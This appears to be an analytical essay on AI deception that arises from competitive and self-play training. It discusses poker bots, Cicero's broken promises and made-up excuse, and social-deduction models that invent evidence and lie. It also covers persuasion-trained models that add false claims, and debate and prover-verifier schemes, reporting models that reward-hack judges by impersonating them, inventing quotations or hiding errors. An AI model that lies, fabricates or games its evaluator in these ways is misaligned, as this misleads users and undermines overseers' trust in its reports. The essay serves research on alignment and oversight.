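In poker, Diplomacy and Werewolf, a player can win by getting others to act on misleading words or moves, so a program rewarded for winning may learn to mislead. This matters more when the people misled have not agreed to a game that allows it. A poker player who bets on a weak hand asserts nothing, and everyone at the table knows that the rules allow the bet. A Werewolf player who claims to be a villager may be lying, but the other players have agreed to play a game that involves lying. A seller who invents a product feature deceives a customer who has made no such agreement.

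### Bluffs from regret

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus to play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players may bet everything they have. In January 2017 it beat four leading professionals over 20 days and 120,000 hands. According to Communications of the ACM, it won by 14.7 big blinds (compulsory opening bets) per hundred hands.

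Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, explain that Libratus first solved a simplified version of the game, which gave it a "blueprint" strategy, and then worked out the later part of each hand in finer detail during play. Facebook AI names the self-play method as counterfactual regret minimisation. For every situation a player can face, the program keeps a running total for each action a:

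R(a) = Σ_t w_t [u_t(a) − u_t(σ_t)]

Here σ_t is the player's strategy in round t of training, u_t is the average payoff, and w_t is the probability that the cards and the other players' choices lead to that situation. A positive total means the player would have done better by choosing action a more often. In the next round, the program plays each action in proportion to its positive total.

Kuhn's three-card game shows how this produces bluffs. Suppose the first player always checks, then calls a bet with the king and folds the queen. The second player has the jack. Checking loses 1, while betting loses 2 against the king and wins 1 against the queen, an average of −0.5. If the second player has been bluffing half the time, the average result is −0.75, so (ignoring the weight w) the regret for bluffing rises by 0.25, and the second player bluffs more. Once the second player bluffs with every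 jack, calling with the queen breaks even on average while folding loses 1, so the first player starts to call. Bluffing then loses more on average than checking, and the second player does less of it. Averaged over many rounds, the second player's bluffing approaches the equilibrium rate of one in three.

A poker program can learn to bluff through self-play without anyone telling it to mislead, and without needing to model its opponent's beliefs. Bluffing at the right rate works even against an opponent who knows that rate exactly, whereas a lie usually fails once the listener knows about it. Bluffing by poker programs is therefore little evidence about lying.

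Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, beat elite professionals at six-player poker in 2019, although the guarantees for two-player games don't apply with six players. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2023), a blog account, describes how Pluribus started from random play and updated one player's strategy at a time over simulated hands.

Some of Pluribus's betting surprised professionals. According to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, it made "donk bets" much more often than they did. A donk bet opens a round with a bet after the player only called in the round before, and professionals usually regard it as a mistake. Smithsonian Magazine also mentions unusual bet sizes and quotes the professional Darren Elias, who thought the program's main strength was mixing its actions at random, which most people can't do consistently. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros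 fold* makes a similar point about Libratus. Professionals learn to read the increments in which people tend to bet and bluff, but Libratus was hard to read. The payoffs explain the randomness, since a predictable bluffer loses money, but they may not explain the donk bets, which could be necessary or just one of several equally good habits.

### Cicero's promises

In Diplomacy, players also negotiate with each other in conversation. Meta's Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022, scored more than twice the human average, and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than once. Before writing to another player, Cicero planned moves for both of them, and its language model wrote a message to fit that plan. Its designers wanted it to be honest, so they trained it on human messages selected as truthful, and they described the result as largely honest and helpful. They also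 filtered out messages that would hurt Cicero's position, such as one warning a rival of an attack, so it could keep secrets.

Peter Park and colleagues disputed the claim that Cicero was honest in a 2024 survey of AI deception. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England that it would help if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England believed it. In another game, a technical failure kept Cicero silent for ten minutes, and it later said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

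Part of the dispute is about what counts as a lie. Cicero made new plans every turn, so it could send a message that matched its plan and then break the promise when a better move came up. Checking messages against current plans doesn't prevent that. But saying that a promise matched the plan at the time hardly covers the North Sea case, where Cicero reached its agreement with Germany before making the promise. The excuse about a girlfriend misled the other players about something outside the game, since they didn't know they were playing a program, and it did nothing for Cicero's position on the board.

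The reward for winning probably had little to do with Cicero's excuse. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu and Xia, 2025) points out that Cicero used reinforcement learning to choose its moves, but not to directly control its messages. Its language model had learned from people, who write this sort of excuse in online games. Competition had more influence on the broken promises, because it taught the program which moves were worth making.

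### Accusations with invented evidence

Sarkar and colleagues did let the reward shape what a model said. They trained a small language model on a version of *Among Us*, in which four crewmates do jobs around a set of rooms while an imposter tries to kill them. When somebody finds a body, the players talk and then vote to eject a suspect. Rewarding only wins and completed jobs gave the crewmates little idea of which messages had helped, so the researchers added two signals. One trained each crewmate to identify the imposter from the evidence. The other rewarded a speaker by

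B_t − B_t′,

where B is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates give to the true imposter, after the message (t) and before it (t′). If a message raises this probability from 0.3 to 0.5 for each of three crewmates, the speaker earns 0.6.

With both signals, crewmates won twice as often as with the ordinary reward. They accused suspects by name and reported sightings, such as a player leaving the room where the body lay. They sometimes made these sightings up, because the formula rewarded them for moving the other players towards the right culprit, whether or not the evidence was true. Imposters, trained on the opposite reward, copied the crewmates' way of talking and accused someone else. Crewmates still won 51 to 56% of games after several rounds of training against improving imposters.

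In early runs the crewmates learned to win by all staying silent and voting out whoever spoke, which was always the imposter. The researchers prevented this by including one crewmate that did not learn and so could not adopt the strategy.

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, used self-play to train one model to play every role in Werewolf, a game in which a few werewolves hide among villagers who try to vote them out. The winning side received a reward of 1 and the losing side 0, with a reduction for players eliminated early. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% when the trained model played as the werewolves. Werewolves hid by posing as plausible villagers, and in one example a werewolf claimed to be the Seer, a villager who can check other players' identities.

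In the study, werewolves who survived to the end hid their identity in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those eliminated earlier. This suggests that hiding helps werewolves survive, but it doesn't show that training made the model hide more, because it doesn't compare the model before and after training. The model had also begun by imitating games between human experts, who lie constantly in Werewolf, and GPT-5 screened out unnatural messages during self-play. Competition may have made the model's lying more effective, but the human games already contained examples of lying.

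Jiang and colleagues also trained a model on everyday disputes, with GPT-5 scoring both sides on their goals and their relationship. The model learned to compromise, for instance by proposing fried chicken tonight and promising a salad bar tomorrow. The researchers count this as a social skill, as it would be between friends. But in training, the conversation ended before the model had to keep its promise, so its score did not depend on whether it would have done so.

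Rewarding a model for winning does not always make it a better liar. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained one player at a time against fixed opponents in several such games. When the reward depended only on the final result, progress was erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended near 0.38. The Assassin in Avalon, who can win for the evil side by identifying a particular good player at the end, improved most clearly. The model learned to say very little in this role, agree briefly with the others and save its effort for that guess.

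The researchers had to reward persuasion directly to get it. They trained a werewolf's ally to draw the other players' votes towards an innocent person of its choice. Its success rose by 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B but by only 2.1% for Qwen3-4B. This is deception within a game, and here the training rewarded it. Zhang and colleagues warn that rewards for influence may need limits based on truthfulness and consent if anyone uses them outside games.

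Self-play in conversational games can also stall. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Impasse*, found that matches between copies of a model often began to end the same way every time. Each result then equals the baseline it is compared with, so learning stops. The researchers restarted learning by giving extra weight to rare results. In a game where each player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word, a small Qwen model trained this way had an average win rate of 57% against three commercial models, compared with 46% when trained with SPIRAL's method.

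### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Models can also change their behaviour without any training of their weights. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max, compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, while a senior one could finish in 10 days but wants at least $6,500. Neither can honestly offer what the client wants, and the client sees only what the bidders say. After a session, a bidder reviews it and rewrites its instructions for the next one.

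The table gives results for two models. Qwen's instructions allowed it to misrepresent itself, while GPT-5's did not mention lying.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | GPT-5 before | GPT-5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Turns with a falsehood | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| False claims per session | 3.88 | 3.82 | 3.46 | 3.92 |

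Ying and colleagues conclude that agents left to improve themselves drift towards deception. But before any revision, every model already told at least one falsehood in more than 80% of sessions, even when nobody had mentioned lying, which left little room for the rate to rise. After revision, Qwen spread its falsehoods over more turns but didn't tell more of them. There was only one round of revision, so the experiment can't show where repeated revision would lead.

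The rise in win rates is even harder to interpret. The "before" figures come from a test in which each bidder made a single pitch. Qwen won 12% of those contests in one seat and 2% in the other, and the paper does not explain who won the remaining 86%. In longer debates between bidders that had not revised anything, the two win rates add up to 100%, so the average bidder won half, and 0.56 is unremarkable by comparison. The falsehood figures are also inconsistent. When a session has only one turn, the share of sessions with a falsehood must equal the share of turns with one, yet the paper gives 0.94 for sessions and 0.70 for turns.

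GPT-4o acted as both the client and the auditor who counted falsehoods, so a quirk of that model could affect both who won and how many falsehoods were counted. A check on 50 sessions eases this concern, since human experts agreed with 96% of the client's choices and mostly agreed about which turns were deceptive. But the experts saw no more of the bidders' true abilities than the client did when choosing, so their agreement with its choices shows only that people would have been misled by the same pitches.

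The scenarios represent deceiving someone outside a game, because a client hiring a developer expects true answers. The version that permits lying is closer to a game, at least for the bidder.

### Customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, also changed the models' weights. They had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Each model wrote two versions of each item, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different characters, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most characters preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the characters' comments. They instructed the models throughout to stay faithful to the source material.

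GPT-4o then looked for misrepresentation in the pitches and, in the other two tasks, for figures that were not in the source. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task | Model | Share of choices won against the untrained model, in points above 50% | Messages flagged before | Messages flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
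| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases and fell in the sixth. The paper's summary makes the pattern look neater by pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales gain comes from the simpler method, under which deception rose by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise comes from text feedback. The summary's election figures combine two different models. Its social media figures, a 7.5% gain and a 188.6% rise in disinformation, come from the same model and method.

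The extra falsehoods also can't explain most of the success. Llama's sales pitches gained 5.9 points, but GPT-4o flagged only 0.3% more of them as false. Even if every additional false pitch had won, most of the gain would have come from something else, such as livelier writing. Falsehood looks more like a by-product of training the model to please an audience than the means of pleasing it. It can still do damage, as when the trained model changed the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 in the source to 80.

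The simulated audience is a weak point because its members saw only the two messages and could not check them. Real customers can read reviews or return a product, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrication. The results also depend on how the researchers described the characters. When they replaced short biographies with age, sex, education, income and place of residence, populist language and misrepresentation in sales still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average.

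Human participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56%), close to the simulated result. So the simulation predicted fairly well what people find appealing, at least for sales. But the test covered only 49 products, and at a rate of 2.6%, only one or two pitches would have contained a misrepresentation, too few to show whether people reward false claims or fail to notice them.

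### Creating deception or selecting it

Poker is the clearest case of competition producing misleading behaviour. The programs started from random play, without human examples, and the payoffs alone determined that they should bluff and roughly how often. Bluffing requires opposed interests, information that one side cannot see, and a gain from acting as if that information were different. Under these conditions, a strong enough learner can be expected to discover bluffing whatever its initial strategy.

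The language models started with many more learned behaviours. Sarkar and colleagues saw untrained imposters copying the crewmates' speech too, though less often, and Ying's bidders lied in nearly every session from the start. El and Zou's method can train a model only on messages it has already written. In all these cases, competition mostly selected from what the model already did. This selection still did harm, almost tripling the share of Qwen's posts with unsupported figures. To find out whether competition can create lying in a language model, researchers would have to start with one that almost never lies, and none of these studies did.

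None of them trained a model with a penalty for false statements either; the closest they came was instructing models not to make them. El and Zou's models were told to be faithful, but false claims usually increased anyway because the audience's choices determined what the models learned. Ying and colleagues told some bidders not to lie because being caught would ruin their reputation, although the client had no way of catching them. In a smaller test of ten scenarios, Gemini won every contract after receiving this advice, with falsehoods in only about 40% of its turns. However, it made more than five false claims per session, compared with under four without the advice.

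A real penalty should change the result if it is large enough and somebody can detect the lies. Suppose a lie raises the chance of winning a contract worth 1 by 0.3, and a checker catches half of all lies. Lying is then worthwhile only if the penalty is below 0.6. If the checker catches only one lie in ten, the penalty has to exceed 3 to deter lying. Detection is easy in *Among Us*, where the simulator knows who was in which room, and in the bidding scenarios, where the auditor has each bidder's true profile, but it is much harder in a real market. Even if the checker caught every false statement, a model could still mislead in other ways. One of El and Zou's trained models described a watch case as made from "high-quality materials", which they consider not strictly false but vague enough to risk misleading customers.

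## Games designed so that winning requires the wanted behaviour

El and Zou's models competed to please an audience that could not check their claims, and false claims usually became more common. Some researchers have instead looked for games in which honesty, clarity or safety is the best way to win, so that self-play strengthens the behaviour people want. But somebody still has to decide who won, and a player may find it easier to influence that decision than to behave well.

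### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game for questions too hard for a person to answer unaided. Two agents see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. The judge didn't need to think of the passport, because Alice had a reason to mention it.

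The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both agents tell the truth at every equilibrium and self-play can get close to one. They support this mathematically with games such as counting the primes below about a billion. One agent, Alice, gives a total for the whole range and for each half. If her total is wrong, so is her figure for at least one half, and the other agent, Bob, says which. They then halve that part of the range in the same way, and after 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check. Alice's best strategy is therefore to give the right total at the start.

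The argument holds only if the judge can follow the last step, the debaters are similar in strength, and training gets near the equilibrium and stays there. Self-play helps keep the debaters evenly matched. It is less certain that training will get near the equilibrium and stay there, because two honest debaters get no practice at exposing lies and may forget how, and then one of them can win by lying again.

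Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. A network that saw six randomly chosen inked pixels named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar each chose three of the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of games, or 74.4% if the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance. When the liar won, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the players could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest player could not point to a gap. Both players chose their pixels by search and were not trained, so the experiment tested only the game.

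*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) objects that the 2018 paper mentions the zero-sum game without formalising or analysing it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines one in which the first player's payoff is the probability that the verifier accepts its case, and the second player's is 1 minus that. Where a suitable protocol exists, the player with the correct answer can always expect the larger payoff, even with limited computing time. But this verifier is a procedure that follows its rules, whereas a human judge can be tired or biased.

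### Lies that nobody can locate

The prime-counting game works only if Bob knows which half contains the error. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports on debates between people in which a dishonest debater could often keep the honest one from locating the error. Their example is a huge number that both debaters know is not prime. The dishonest debater claims it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to say which.

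Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, since a judge could learn to distrust it. But they could build similar arguments for every physics question they had been studying. The judge sees a long argument in which almost every step is correct. One debater says it probably contains no error and the other says it probably does, and an honest argument can look the same. Changes to the rules had dealt with evasive and ambiguous debaters, but the researchers had no remedy for this problem. They concluded that debate can verify only arguments that are short enough to search for a flaw or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a new form of debate intended to avoid the problem.

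### Training models to win debates

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model to argue about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4, could read only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. One debater defended the right answer to a question and the other defended a tempting wrong one. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected final confidence in that debater's side. For comparison, the researchers also trained "consultants", which argued for an assigned answer with no opponent.

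Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although nobody rewarded the debaters for accuracy. Consultant training did not raise it. After training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves.

| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
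| Two consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| Two debaters who can answer each other | 77% |

Most of the advantage comes from hearing both sides, and little comes from the replies. Judgments were just as accurate when each side gave only one speech and had no chance to refute the other. The experiment therefore supports debate as a training method but gives little support to the claim about refuting lies.

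In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini family on competition mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) The model played two roles, solving a problem as Alice and criticising the solution as Bob. A much weaker Gemini model, which did not learn during training, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she got a reward of 0.75 and Bob got 0.25.

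When Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising but her accuracy peaked and then fell. She had learned to fool the judge, most often by writing comments as if she were the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. With Bob as an opponent, her accuracy levelled off instead of falling. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The levelling off may matter more than the two-point gain, since someone without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. But some of it may come from slower learning, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate.

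Only the judge defines correctness in this game, and Bob learned to exploit it too. In early runs he wrote longer and longer critiques, won almost every time, and taught Alice nothing useful. The researchers had to limit his critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Even then he used bold type and capitals, and against a deliberately weakened judge he invented quotations from Alice's work. In some runs his instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but he earned more reward when the judge rejected them, and late in training he rarely conceded that a solution was correct.

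In their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton reply that Bob's honesty mostly doesn't matter. Developers would discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answer, so he may lie as long as his pressure on Alice improves her answers. They worry that a word limit could also stop him from explaining a subtle flaw. They add that debate fails if the two players collude, so it has to start with models that are not already inclined to collude.

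Irving and colleagues considered the objection that training a powerful system to be convincing sounds dangerous. They answered that the obvious alternative, rewarding both agents when both are honest, looks worse. Nobody can define honesty in advance, so the agents could agree on a consistent lie and neither would have a reason to expose it.

### Can people judge a debate?

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant instead of a debate, it ended at about 50%. The researchers had arranged for around half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject, which helps to explain the low starting figure. Guessing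 would have scored 50%, so more than half of the rise only brought the judges up to chance. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests one reason for such differences, finding that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

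Rhetoric can also sway people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of them, one side's speeches used a technique such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These techniques shifted verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit.

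The result is probably a poor guide to how much harm rhetoric would do in a real debate. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy. They also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. But the result could also understate the harm, because these techniques came from instructions, and a debater trained against human judges might find more effective ones.

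### Helpful and sneaky provers

A correct answer is less useful if nobody can tell that it is correct. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a GPT-4-type model on school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem several times, and its working eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

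The researchers then added a second model, the verifier, typically about a thousandth of the size of the first, called the prover. Each round goes as follows:

1. The verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions, learning to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover receives new problems and, for each, a randomly assigned role. In the helpful role it should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier. In the sneaky role it should write a convincing solution that is wrong.
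3. An answer key establishes whether the final answer is right, and the prover learns from a reward that combines this with the verifier's score.
4. The prover's new solutions join the verifier's training examples, and both models start the next round from their original settings.

The prover's reward depends on v, the verifier's score minus the average score for that problem and role. If v is zero or less, the reward is −1. Otherwise, the reward is v if the answer suits the prover's role and −v if it does not. If v is 1.5, a correct solution earns +1.5 in the helpful role and −1.5 in the sneaky one.

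Over the rounds, the errors in the sneaky solutions shrank from obvious blunders to small slips, such as one wrong equation, and the verifier became harder to fool. The helpful solutions became more accurate and easier for the contractors to check. By the end, they were as easy to check as the original model's solutions and correct much more often, though not as often as those of the model trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". They think it may be avoidable if one model finds the answer by any method and another writes the explanation.

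They also tested the verifiers by training new sneaky provers against them. After the first round, none of these provers could fool a verifier one-hundredth their size within 8,000 training steps. The verifiers held up better than the Go programs did after nine rounds of similar training, but school mathematics offers fewer places to hide a mistake, and a longer attack might have succeeded. A verifier as large as the prover did not become robust, and a verifier one ten-thousandth of the prover's size made training unstable.

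In this game, the answer key defines correctness and the verifier stands in for a human reader. The key covers only the final answer, so bad reasoning that ends in the right number can still win if the verifier accepts it. The players can also make the verifier's task too easy. The researchers suspect that under another reward, which put playing the assigned role ahead of persuasion, the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking any mathematics. They prefer the reward above partly because it pushes the sneaky prover to be convincing first. They hope that clear writing learned in mathematics will carry over to subjects with no answer key, but they did not test this.

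### When preferences go round in a circle

Developers usually teach a language model what people like by asking annotators to compare pairs of answers and fitting a single score to each answer. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, this assumes that preferences are transitive, and they may not be. Suppose three equal groups of annotators rank a brief, a detailed and a humorous answer:

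| Group | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | brief | detailed | humorous |
| 2 | detailed | humorous | brief |
| 3 | humorous | brief | detailed |

Two thirds prefer brief to detailed, two thirds prefer detailed to humorous, and two thirds prefer humorous to brief. No set of scores can represent this, because the first two preferences require brief to score higher than humorous, and the third requires the opposite.

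*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats the comparison as a game instead. Two policies each write an answer, and the first policy's payoff is P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers its answer y to the other answer y′. The two payoffs always add up to 1. At an equilibrium, a policy's answers win at least half the time against those of any other policy. In the example, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. This is a fair compromise between the groups, but for any answer a reader gets, there is another that two thirds of the annotators would have preferred.

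The method also penalises each policy for moving away from the initial model μ, with a strength β. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the game then has exactly one equilibrium, π\*, which is of a type that economists call a quantal response equilibrium. It satisfies

π\*(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π\*) / β ),

where P(y ≻ π\*) is the chance that y beats an answer drawn from π\*. If β is 0.1 and two answers start out equally likely, one that wins 60% of these comparisons ends up 2.7 times as likely as one that wins 50%. If both win equally often, they keep their original proportions. As with the human anchor in Diplomacy, the penalty settles what the payoff leaves open.

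The researchers trained the policy against a blend of its current and initial versions to find this equilibrium. They proved that the final policy converges, not just the average policy as in fictitious play. The proof only covers cases small enough to list a probability for every answer. For language models, they used an approximation, which they tested on text summarisation.

Annotators' choices alone define good behaviour in this game, so a player can win with answers that people prefer for bad reasons. If 51% of annotators prefer a flattering answer to every alternative, the equilibrium without a penalty is to flatter every time, and the other 49% have no influence. The penalty limits flattery only by discouraging all changes to the model, including good ones.

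### Attackers and defenders

Developers also use self-play to make language models refuse harmful requests. An attacker writes a request meant to draw out a harmful reply, and a defender answers it. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model plays both roles and learns from both. When only the attacker learned, its requests narrowed to a few themes, much as each Go adversary kept using the one flaw it had found. When the defender learned too, those themes stopped working and the attacks stayed varied.

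*GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacker alongside a varied group of defenders. The attacker finds a weakness, the defenders learn to resist it, and the attacker moves on to another, rather like the phases of hide-and-seek. The attacker improved over the run, and held-out defenders became more robust. The researchers used several defenders because early trials with only one had produced less varied attacks.

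The rule or model that judges whether a reply is harmful defines the desired behaviour. A defender rewarded only for avoiding harmful replies can win by refusing everything, so the reward must also value useful answers to harmless requests. An attacker may win because the judge wrongly judges a harmless reply to be harmful. When one model plays both sides, the attacker may also share the defender's blind spots and so never test them. A fall in the attacker's success rate during training therefore does not show that the defender is safe. A stricter test is to train a new attacker against the finished defender, as was done with KataGo.
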